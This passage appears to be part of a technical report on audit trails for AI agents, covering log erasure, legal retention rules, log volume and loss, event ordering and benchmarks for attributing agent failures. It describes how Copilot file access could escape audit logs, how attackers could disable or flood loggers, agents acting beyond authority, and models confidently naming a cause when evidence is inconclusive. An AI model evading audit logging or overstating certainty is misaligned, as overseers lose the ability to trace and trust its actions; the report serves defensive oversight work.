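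Encryption also lets a company erase content without breaking the chain. If the company destroys the key, the content becomes unreadable but the hashes still match, though whether this satisfies data-protection law is a separate question. Destroying only the record key isn't enough, because the company can derive it again from the batch key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore says that the company must destroy or replace the batch key. For the same reason, the company can't keep the master secret in a form that would let it derive the batch key again. Erasing one customer's details this way could make a hundred records unreadable unless the company first re-encrypted the others. Using a separate random key for each record would avoid this problem, but the company would have to store and protect every key.

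The remaining hash can still reveal content that is easy to guess. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for his public log because anyone could hash likely addresses and look for a match. A short approval message with a predictable format could be guessed the same way. Adding a random value to the content before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the key, would make such guessing impractical.

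Crosby and Wallach offer another way to handle records that the company no longer needs. Each part of their tree carries a summary of the records below it, such as whether any of them must be kept. The company can delete expired records, and an auditor can use the remaining hashes and summaries to verify that it deleted nothing else.

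## What laws and standards require to be logged and kept

No single law determines when a company can delete records of its AI agents' activity. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from agents with certain uses, but not before December 2027. Older rules on health records, payment cards and financial accounts already apply to agents because those rules cover any access to the data. Data-protection law, by contrast, limits how long a company may keep the personal details that appear in prompts.

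### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its obligations concern systems it classifies as high-risk. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

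Article 12 governs the system's design, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text, the system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk to people, or may have changed substantially since the provider assessed it
- monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market
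- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use

The provider has to work out which events those are. Article 12 lists compulsory fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants might well want most of the eight fields in *Agent Flight Recorder*, but Article 12 doesn't mention approvals, delegation or the text an agent has read, and it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

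Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets this rule for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires of them.

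The phrase "under their control" matters when a company rents an agent. If a vendor runs a recruitment agent's harness on its own servers, the vendor controls the harness's logs and has to keep them. The company using the agent has to keep only the logs it controls, which may be very few. The company would be wise to secure access to the rest by contract.

Six months of logs would have been enough for the invoice fraud, which came to light after three weeks. Six months may be too short for a recruitment agent, because rejected applicants in some countries have longer than that to bring a claim. A company that deleted all its logs after exactly six months could struggle to argue that the period was appropriate.

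### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems with listed uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities had been slow to set up arrangements for assessing systems.

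If a company puts a high-risk agent into service before the relevant date, the regulation's duties apply only if the agent's design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Few agents stay unchanged for long. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing an agent's model might qualify, and giving a scheduling agent the power to suspend workers almost certainly would.

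### Which workplace agents are high-risk

An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but most office agents would qualify only through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive and classify a system by what its provider intends it to do. The list still covers a use when a person must approve each decision.

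The invoice agent is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it can lose €18,400 in one call. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, even if a manager makes the final choice. The table applies the draft guidelines to some other office tasks.

| Agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No | The listed use concerns people, not companies |
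| Assigning shifts by punctuality and customer ratings | Yes | It allocates work according to individual behaviour |
| Assigning jobs by availability or possession of a forklift permit | No | The criteria are neutral and tied to the job |
| Scoring clerks on invoices processed per hour | Yes | It evaluates performance |
| Warning only the clerk that an email has the wrong recipient | No | It supports the worker and reports to nobody else |
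| Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end | No | It makes no judgement and suggests no decision |

Systems within a listed area can be exempt if they do narrow or preparatory tasks, as the contract reminder does. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

The rules still apply when the work is split between agents. If one agent collected attendance records, a second turned them into scores and a third assigned shifts, the European Commission would treat all three as a single system. The first agent would lose any exemption it would have on its own, because the combined system influences decisions about people.

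The guidelines could have their widest effect on general-purpose office assistants. If a vendor presents an assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding personnel decisions in the terms of service wouldn't help a vendor whose sales material showed the assistant ranking candidates. A customer that used an agent sold for office administration to score employees would change the agent's intended purpose and take on a provider's duties, including the logging design required by Article 12.

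All this could still change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

### Older rules that already reach agents

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. This applies whether a nurse or an agent opens a patient's file. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, and it defines users to include entities as well as people. A hospital would have trouble meeting this requirement if its agents shared one service account with its billing scripts.

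HIPAA requires covered organisations to keep written policies, and records of any activity the rule says to document, for six years. It doesn't specify how long to keep raw access logs, but a cautious hospital may keep them for six years too.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of contractual rules rather than a law, and it is more specific. Companies that handle card data must log access to it, along with administrators' actions, failed access attempts and any interruption of the logging itself. Each entry must identify:

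- the user
- the type of event and its time
- whether it succeeded
- where it originated
- which data or system it affected

The company must keep these logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. The standard would cover an agent that issues card refunds, but not the invoice agent, which pays by bank transfer. A refund log could meet the standard without including the customer's message or the policy that allowed the refund.

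Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep ledgers for six years and business communications for three. If an agent emails a client about a trade, the broker may have to keep that email as it would an employee's. Since 2023, brokers have been able to choose between storage that nobody can overwrite and a system with a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. Where applicable, the trail must also identify the individual who made each change, which is difficult if an agent made it through a shared login.

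Regulators have begun to mention agents in guidance for this sector. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond their authority and that long chains of steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, but didn't set a new retention period.

Ordinary bookkeeping law would matter most to the manufacturer. If the company is French, the Commercial Code requires it to keep accounting records and supporting documents for ten years. These would include the invoice and the payment entry, and arguably the finance manager's approval. The bank-check agent's reply is harder to classify, and there is no obvious reason under the code to keep the prompts.

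### NIST's catalogue of audit controls

The laws leave much of the detail to each organisation. Many organisations take it from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and others often adopt. Five of its controls cover most of what an agent's audit trail needs.

| Control | What the organisation must do | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
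| Event logging (AU-2) | Choose which events to log, justify the choice and review it | Include tool calls, refusals and approvals as well as logins |
| Content of records (AU-3) | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved | Name the agent, the clerk and both bank accounts |
| Protection (AU-9) | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Deny the agent's account any right to edit the log |
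| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | Obtain irrefutable evidence of who performed chosen actions | Tie the payment to the agent and to the clerk it acted for |
| Retention (AU-11) | Keep records for a period that the organisation sets | Match the period to bookkeeping law and likely disputes |

Event selection comes first because the other controls protect only what the organisation chose to record.

The non-repudiation control covers a process acting on behalf of an individual. That description fits an AI agent well, although NIST wrote it before such agents were common. NIST's baselines require the control only for systems whose failure would have severe consequences. How to meet it for an agent is still unsettled, as the questions in NIST's concept paper indicate. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its control catalogue to AI, with sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

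### A logging standard that is still a draft

The catalogue applies to any computer system, but an international standard specifically for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), closed on 10 February. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk-management system.

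The European standard prEN 18229-1 will matter more for companies subject to the AI Act. In June it was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. Smith explains that European standards of this kind build on the international work and map it to the Act's requirements. A company that follows the finished European version would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they find otherwise. A company that follows only the international standard wouldn't get this presumption.

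A vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with ISO/IEC 24970 until ISO publishes it. The earlier draft carried a warning that it could change and that nobody should call it an international standard yet.

### Dividing the work among developers, deployers and orchestrators

The AI Act gives providers and deployers nearly identical duties to keep logs, but does not specify who should make the logs useful. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents is more specific, but has no legal force.

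Under its division of responsibilities, the developer of an agent builds logging that must capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the disputed reasoning traces. The developer also builds a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer then adapts the logging to its own circumstances, protects the logs, makes them tamper-evident and connects them to monitoring and alerts. If several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work among them, has to keep their audit trails coherent, even when the agents belong to different companies.

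Suppose the manufacturer bought its invoice agent from one vendor and its bank-check agent from another, and connected them on its own platform. Each vendor would have to supply adequate logging, but the manufacturer would have to ensure that the two sets of records shared an identifier. If the first vendor's software had called the bank-check agent on its own, the first vendor would have to ensure this instead. The rule is less helpful when two companies each run an orchestrator and pass work between them, since it could make either company responsible for the shared identifier and neither might provide it.

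The companion report also finds regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That is true of some guidance. For example, China's national computer emergency team recommends a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. But of these three properties, Article 12 of the AI Act clearly requires only automatic logging.

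### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

A thorough record of an agent's work also contains personal data. The invoice email might contain a salesperson's name and phone number, and the trace shows when the clerk signed in and how quickly the manager clicked "approve". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep such data only as long as necessary for the purpose for which it is used. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions.

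One exception to the right to erasure applies when EU or national law obliges the company to keep the data. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The minimum should help a company refuse a request to erase data from a high-risk agent's logs before six months have passed. After that, the company needs another reason to keep the logs, such as a purpose that takes longer to fulfil. The AI Act gives the company no reason to keep the logs of an agent that isn't high-risk.

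A duty under US law doesn't count for this exception. A brokerage with staff in Paris couldn't refuse an employee's request to delete data merely because Rule 17a-4 required it to keep that data, so it might struggle to comply with both laws. To refuse, it would need another exception, such as the one for data needed for a legal claim.

The legal-claims exception would cover the manufacturer once the supplier had called to ask about its money. Until then there was no dispute, and keeping every prompt for ten years in case one arose would be hard to defend. A workable schedule might keep the payment and approval records for ten years and the full text of prompts for perhaps six months, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reported a problem. If a fraud were discovered in the seventh month, however, the manufacturer might have a hash of the email but not the email itself. NIST's catalogue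 also has an optional control that limits how much personal information goes into audit records.

#### Erasure from a log that nobody can edit

The GDPR doesn't mention erasing a record by destroying its encryption key. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, considered this method for blockchains in 2018 and wrote that making the data practically inaccessible comes close to the effect of erasure. It left open whether the two were equivalent. A company that relies on the method can reasonably argue that it counts as erasure, but has no guarantee that the argument will be accepted.

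The text of the invoice email could be in the mailbox, the trace store, the security team's SIEM and the model provider's logs as well as the audit trail. Destroying one key would not affect the other copies.

#### When an audit trail becomes staff monitoring

An audit trail kept to investigate agents can easily become a tool for judging employees. The European Commission would not class an AI system as high-risk if an employer used it only to meet outside legal duties, such as logging transactions under market-abuse rules, or only to protect company property and assets. Searching the manufacturer's action records for fraud would therefore not make an AI system high-risk.

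If a manager then used the monitoring system to find out which clerk approved invoices most slowly, it would be monitoring performance, which is a listed use. The company would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives first, and keep the system's own logs for at least six months.

#### What the model provider keeps

Model providers keep prompts for their own reasons, mainly to detect abuse. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept business customers' API prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and Google kept those from the Gemini API for 55 days. OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for it to keep nothing.

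These periods are too short for a company to treat the provider's copy as its archive. If the manufacturer hadn't saved the invoice agent's prompts itself, it would have had about a week after the supplier's call to ask OpenAI for them, with no guarantee of getting them.

A court can also require a provider to keep data beyond its usual deletion period. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until late September and covered business customers who hadn't arranged for zero retention. A company that had promised its own customers deletion within 30 days could not have kept that promise.

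### Duties, contents and periods

| Source | Who has the duty | What to log or keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Ability to record events relevant to risk, substantial change and monitoring | Over the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
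| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | The same |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health organisations and contractors | Activity in systems with electronic health information | No set period for raw logs; six years for required documentation |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | Access to card data, administrators' actions, failed attempts | 12 months, the latest three immediately available |
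| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Ledgers, business communications and other records | Six years for ledgers, three for communications |
| French Commercial Code | French companies | Accounting records and supporting documents | Ten years |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by choice | Events that the organisation selects | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Nobody while it is a draft | Events in AI systems | No duty yet |
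| Singapore Consensus | Developers, deployers and orchestrators, voluntarily | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | No period given |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Only the personal data that the purpose requires | No longer than the purpose requires |

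## Speed, volume and gaps in the record

The manufacturer's invoice agent might produce a hundred action records on a busy day, and one person could read them all. A company with 500 agents that each take one action a second would produce 43.2 million records a day. At 512 bytes each, the size measured for *Agent Flight Recorder*, these would take up about 22 GB. Storing 20 KB of content with each record, such as a prompt or a tool's result, would add about 860 GB. Over the six months of storage that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, the total would reach about 160 TB, which a large company can afford. But reading one day's records, at a minute each, would take 90,000 people eight hours.

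### What deployed agents produce

Measurements from 2026 suggest that these numbers are high for most companies but not for the largest services. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses telemetry from Microsoft 365. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of coding agents that GitHub runs on its own servers for popular public projects. The last column below shows each total divided by the time it covers.

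| Deployment | Period | Sessions | Activity | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined 500 agents | One day | n/a | 43.2 million actions | 500 |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research | Eight days in June 2026 | 691,293 | 17.0 million model calls | 25 |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat | 24 hours in July 2026 | 13.2 million | 104.0 million model calls | 1,204 |
| GitHub's cloud agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | 635,886 | 28.5 million tool calls | 0.7 |

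A model call can lead to several tool calls or none, so the Microsoft figures are only a rough guide to the length of an audit trail. Both Microsoft products also serve many organisations.

One action a second is fast for an agent running one session. The median gap between steps in a session was 6 to 10 seconds in all four Microsoft products that Arya and colleagues studied. But what a company calls one agent is often many simultaneous sessions. Enterprise Chat had about 349,000 sessions running at once.

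The record of a single session is long enough to be tedious to read. Richards and colleagues counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. *TraceDance* (2026) reports 52.4 for Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw, and *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents made about 11 tool calls for each user request. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran 35,037 sessions in 24 hours. If those sessions averaged as many tool calls as the Claude Code ones, the agent would have made about 1.8 million calls in that time.

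The allowance of 20 KB per action is too small for storing whole prompts. In Deep Research, the median prompt grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 (roughly 270 KB of English text) by the thirtieth call. About 80% of the tokens came from text the system had already processed and cached. A recorder that stored only the new text at each step, with a reference to the rest, would save most of that space.

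Labels can also mislead at this scale. The OpenClaw sessions used in *TraceDance* averaged 10.7 messages labelled "user", but the harness generated 7.4 of these, including reminders and scheduled prompts. An investigator who relied on the label would attribute most of these messages to a person who didn't write them.

### Records that vanish under load

The storage estimate assumes that every record reaches the disk. In September 2026, Jing tested what happens when several programs add records to the same log file without coordinating (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*).

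| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Losses like these can occur when two programs find the end of the file at the same moment and write in the same place. One record overwrites the other, or parts of both end up on one line. Jing found 12 such torn lines. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without a warning, so they would have gone unnoticed without a separate check to count them.

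The loss is worse than it looks because an investigation usually needs several records. The invoice payment produced at least four. If each had an independent 31.32% chance of being lost, all four would survive about 22% of the time.

Jing fixed the problem with a lock, which lets only one program write at a time, and a forced write, which makes the program wait until the record is on the disk, not just in memory. The log then lost nothing in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Even before the fix, the log had captured everything in tests that ran one action at a time, so a company should test its recorder under the load it expects.

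*Agent Flight Recorder* avoids collisions by sending every record through a single writer. At 500 records a second, that writer has two milliseconds for each. The prototype typically takes about 48 microseconds, well within that limit, but it pauses for about 30 milliseconds whenever it completes a batch. In that time, 15 more records would arrive and have to wait in a queue. If the queue were only in memory, a crash would erase them.

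A hash chain doesn't reveal this kind of loss, because the writer links whatever records arrive. If each harness numbered its records before sending them, a jump from 41 to 43 would show that one was missing. Losing the latest record would leave no jump, so the harness should also report its latest number at regular intervals.

#### Searches that slow down

Jing's log also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut the time for recent records to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 milliseconds.

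Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. The 500 agents would produce that many lines in 100 seconds. At that volume, investigators and the control software both need a proper index. If the software has to look up an earlier approval before it allows a payment, a slow log delays the payment. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly requesting very old records.

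### Sampling

Engineers often deal with volume by keeping only some traces. They may choose which to keep at the start of each task, for example by selecting one task in a hundred at random. They may also wait until a task ends and keep its trace if it contains errors or the task took unusually long. Both methods work well for debugging.

Random sampling at 1% would miss the fraudulent payment 99 times out of 100. Waiting for an error before keeping a trace might be worse, because every step in the invoice trace succeeded at normal speed.

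Sampling also makes gaps ambiguous. If a company normally discards 99% of its traces, nobody can tell from a missing trace whether the action happened, and an insider who deleted a trace could blame the sampling.

If the harness, the tool gateway and the payment system each independently keep a random tenth of their records, all three will have a record of the same payment only once in a thousand cases. They can avoid this by sharing one sampling decision, which the flags in `traceparent` can carry, but payments outside the sample will still be missing from their records.

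A company can sample its debugging traces and still keep an action record for every payment, approval and refusal. For the imagined fleet, these records take up 22 GB a day, which is cheap enough to store. The large savings come from storing less of the content. The company could keep all of it for payments and only a sample for routine lookups.

### Which event came first

The order of events can decide who is to blame. Suppose the manager approved the invoice at 14:01 and the agent paid it at 14:02. If the approval server's clock ran 90 seconds fast, the records would show the approval at 14:02:30, 30 seconds after the payment, and the agent would appear to have paid without permission.

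Synchronising the clocks reduces such errors, but logging delays can also cause them, as with the late audit entry in the staged Entra incident. Each record should therefore include both the time the action happened and the time the record reached the log.

Links between records are better evidence of the order of events than clocks are. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order events with counters. Each machine attaches its counter to every message, and the recipient moves its own counter past that value. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect, even if the machines' clocks are wrong. But a lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, because unrelated events have numbers too.

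*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a simpler counter that numbers records in the order they reach one recorder. When an agent makes several tool calls at once, that order may be meaningless, so the recorder can mark the calls as simultaneous. It uses hashes to order records from two different agents. The bank-check agent's record contains the hash of the invoice agent's request, so it must have been written after the request. The payment record should also include the approval's hash, so that showing which came first doesn't depend on the approval server's clock.

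### Whether an agent should stop when its logger fails

The log's disk will eventually fill up or its server will go down, and agents must then either continue without a record or stop working. If they continue, an attacker can disable the logger and act unlogged, but if they stop, an attacker can fill the disk to halt the work that depends on them.

NIST's control catalogue requires an alert when logging fails and lets each organisation decide what else should happen. A stricter optional control calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a limited mode of operation, unless another way of logging is available.

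*Agent Flight Recorder* lets agents keep running when the blockchain that receives its hashes is unavailable. This is reasonable because the local records still exist, although they could be altered undetected for longer. But an operator could also delay publication deliberately, so somebody outside the company should watch for irregular intervals between published hashes. Losing the local recorder is more serious because no records would exist to publish later.

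The best rule probably depends on the action. The invoice agent could keep looking up suppliers while the harness stored its records locally, but it should not pay anyone. Few suppliers would notice a payment that arrived an hour late, and reversing a wrong one may be impossible. Stopping a hospital agent that passes urgent test results to doctors could do more harm than a missing record, so the hospital might let it continue and have staff write down what it sent.

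To enforce this rule, the harness has to hold back each payment until the log confirms that it has saved the record.

### An intact record can still be incomplete

Hash chains and published hashes protect only the records that exist. An action that bypasses the gateway where *Agent Flight Recorder* sits leaves no record. Published hashes can reveal that a batch is missing, but not that someone suppressed a single event before it was added to a batch.

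Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap of this kind in 2025. Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without any entry for that access in the customer's audit log. A user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault in August. Korman did not report a failed investigation, but a company that had searched its log to find out which files a departing employee had read through Copilot could have received a wrong answer, even if nobody had altered the log.

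Missing records limited a small inquiry in *Codified Context* (2026), a study of how coding agents worked on one large software project. The 283 sessions spanned 70 days, but a routine cache cleanup had deleted some early history files, and data on which agents had called which others covered only 31 days.

Large collections have gaps too. Judging by the averages Richards and colleagues report, roughly 11,000 of their sessions, just under 2%, have no log entries. The data doesn't identify the model for 25.3% of all sessions. The researchers also found a spike in late 2025, when 35,080 of 54,299 sessions in about two weeks were requests for code review, a type that was rare at other times. They suspect that GitHub only briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. An analyst unaware of this possibility might conclude that developers had suddenly changed their habits.

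#### Comparing the log with other systems

The usual remedy is reconciliation, as when accountants compare a company's books with its bank statement. The manufacturer could compare its audit trail with the payment system's log every night.

| Payment system | Audit trail | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Matching record | Normal, if the account and amount also agree |
| Payment | No record | A lost record, stolen credentials or a route around the recorder |
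| No payment | Record of a successful payment | A false record, a wrong identifier or a delay in processing |

The comparison has to match individual payments, because the totals can still agree when one record is missing and another is duplicated. Both systems therefore need to record the same identifier for each payment. The agent also needs its own account. If it shares `svc-finance` with a nightly script, the script's payments will look like agent payments with missing records.

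Reconciliation works best for actions that leave a lasting result elsewhere. It would catch an unrecorded transfer but might miss an unrecorded look at a supplier's file, because many applications log changes but not reads. It is also useless if both logs depend on the same faulty component. The manufacturer doesn't control the bank's statement, so it is a better check than the payment system's log.

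#### Making the gateway harder to avoid

A company can also make the recorded path the only one that works. If only the tool gateway has the credentials for the payment system, an agent can't make payments by another route. An outsider would still have to trust that the gateway records everything it forwards.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of the software running in it. A verifier could compare this statement with the published version of the gateway to confirm that nobody had removed the recorder. This remains a proposal, and the statement would not cover actions taken outside the gateway. Anyone who stole the signing key could also forge the statement.

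*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a different remedy for text, embedding a signal in what each agent writes so that an investigator can later identify the source without relying only on the logs. This could help with a long report that several agents wrote together. It would not help with a bank transfer, and a reply as short as "details are fine" probably has too few words to contain a reliable signal.

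### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even a complete log may not show why an agent failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without good analysis, a full trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, experts identified the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models' best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

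People found it hard as well. The three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers. Budgeting time at a minute per record therefore looks like the wrong approach. If the 500 agents took 50 actions per task and 1% of tasks failed, the company would have 8,640 failed tasks a day, and investigating them at 27 minutes each would still need nearly 500 people.

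#### Newer models and longer runs

Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on runs from Who&When. The best result for identifying the exact step was 52.4% on short runs, which average 9 steps, and 39.3% on long runs, which average 29. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long runs, in which case 39.3% would be 11 correct answers.

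They also found that small open models contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. One model named the right step in at most 20.6% of the short runs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 44.4%. This method requires access to the model's internals, which the providers of most leading models don't offer.

The original mistake in a long run is still hard to find. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original mistake. Five existing methods found the exact step in 2.8–13.2% of runs, and a new method found it in 24.1%. The new method searches the log for suspicious steps, then checks whether each mistake was already present in an earlier instruction. All six methods used the same relatively small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash,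 so they might do better with a stronger one.

| Test | Responsible agent or role found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs, 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Each figure is the best in its column, and in some rows the two figures come from different models or methods. The responsible agent is easier to find partly because there are fewer candidates. In LongRCA Bench, always naming the agent most often responsible in each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time.

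Knowing roughly where an error occurred can still save work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that located the critical error to within five steps in 72.8% of cases. A person could check those steps quickly, although that margin covers most of a nine-step run.

Much higher scores usually come from artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of runs where researchers had inserted the error, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another test. A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy should say which kind of failure it tested on.

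#### TRAIL and reading one step at a time

In Who&When, a model has to find one decisive error per run, but many runs contain several. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 841 annotated errors in 148 OpenTelemetry-format traces. Models had to locate each error and name its type, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Reading a long trace in one go seems to be part of the difficulty. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, then combined the results with checks on the whole run. On TRAIL's two groups of traces, 61.6% and 63.8% of the errors this method reported had the right location and type, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% when the same model read each whole trace at once.

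Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their score is the share of reported errors that were correct, so it doesn't show how many errors the system missed. They also used a language model to translate their system's findings into TRAIL's categories. The improvement is large enough that these issues probably don't explain all of it. By contrast, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o never found the exact step in 143 TRAIL traces, and that always guessing the middle step did better.

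#### Disagreement about the right answer

These scores treat the experts' answers as correct, but experts often disagree. For LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and the same role 66.1% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked three people to mark every step that contributed to a failure. All three agreed on just 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one person.

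Part of the disagreement is about responsibility rather than facts. Under the definition used for Who&When, the decisive error in the invoice case might be the invoice agent's vague request to the bank-check agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the failure to a later participant if that participant had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. That would be the bank-check agent, or the finance manager if the company expected the manager to check the account. The same log supports all three answers, so choosing between them requires a policy on who is supposed to check what.

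#### What the log has to contain

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the contents of a log matter by removing some of the information from full records of 220 failed runs. The table shows the results for an agent that could search the log as it worked. "Background" means the task instructions, the agents' settings and the system's design.

| Contents of the log | Agent found | Step found |
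|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without background | 57% | 23% |
| Without what each agent had read | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

When the investigating agent could also rerun a failed task from a chosen point and change one step, it found the step that caused the failure in 33.3% of cases. That is a small gain for a lot of extra work, and some real actions, such as bank transfers, can't be rerun. Chen and colleagues also estimate that people couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from the agents' outputs alone.

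In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) found an even larger effect with artificial failures that resemble the invoice fraud. An agent picks the wrong record early on, and every later step works correctly on that record. With the full trace, five leading models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu kept only basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still detected almost every failure but located the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always pointed to the later step where the damage appeared.

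An OpenTelemetry deployment that also recorded prompts and tool results should do better than this stripped-down version, but those fields are off by default. Without the content of the decision, none of the five models found the origin of a single failure, even when they had everything else. Full traces were much less helpful on natural failures, where the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, and in none when the content was removed.

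Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that a log is insufficient. They created pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was inconclusive. In the more detailed pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but didn't change it for the other two.

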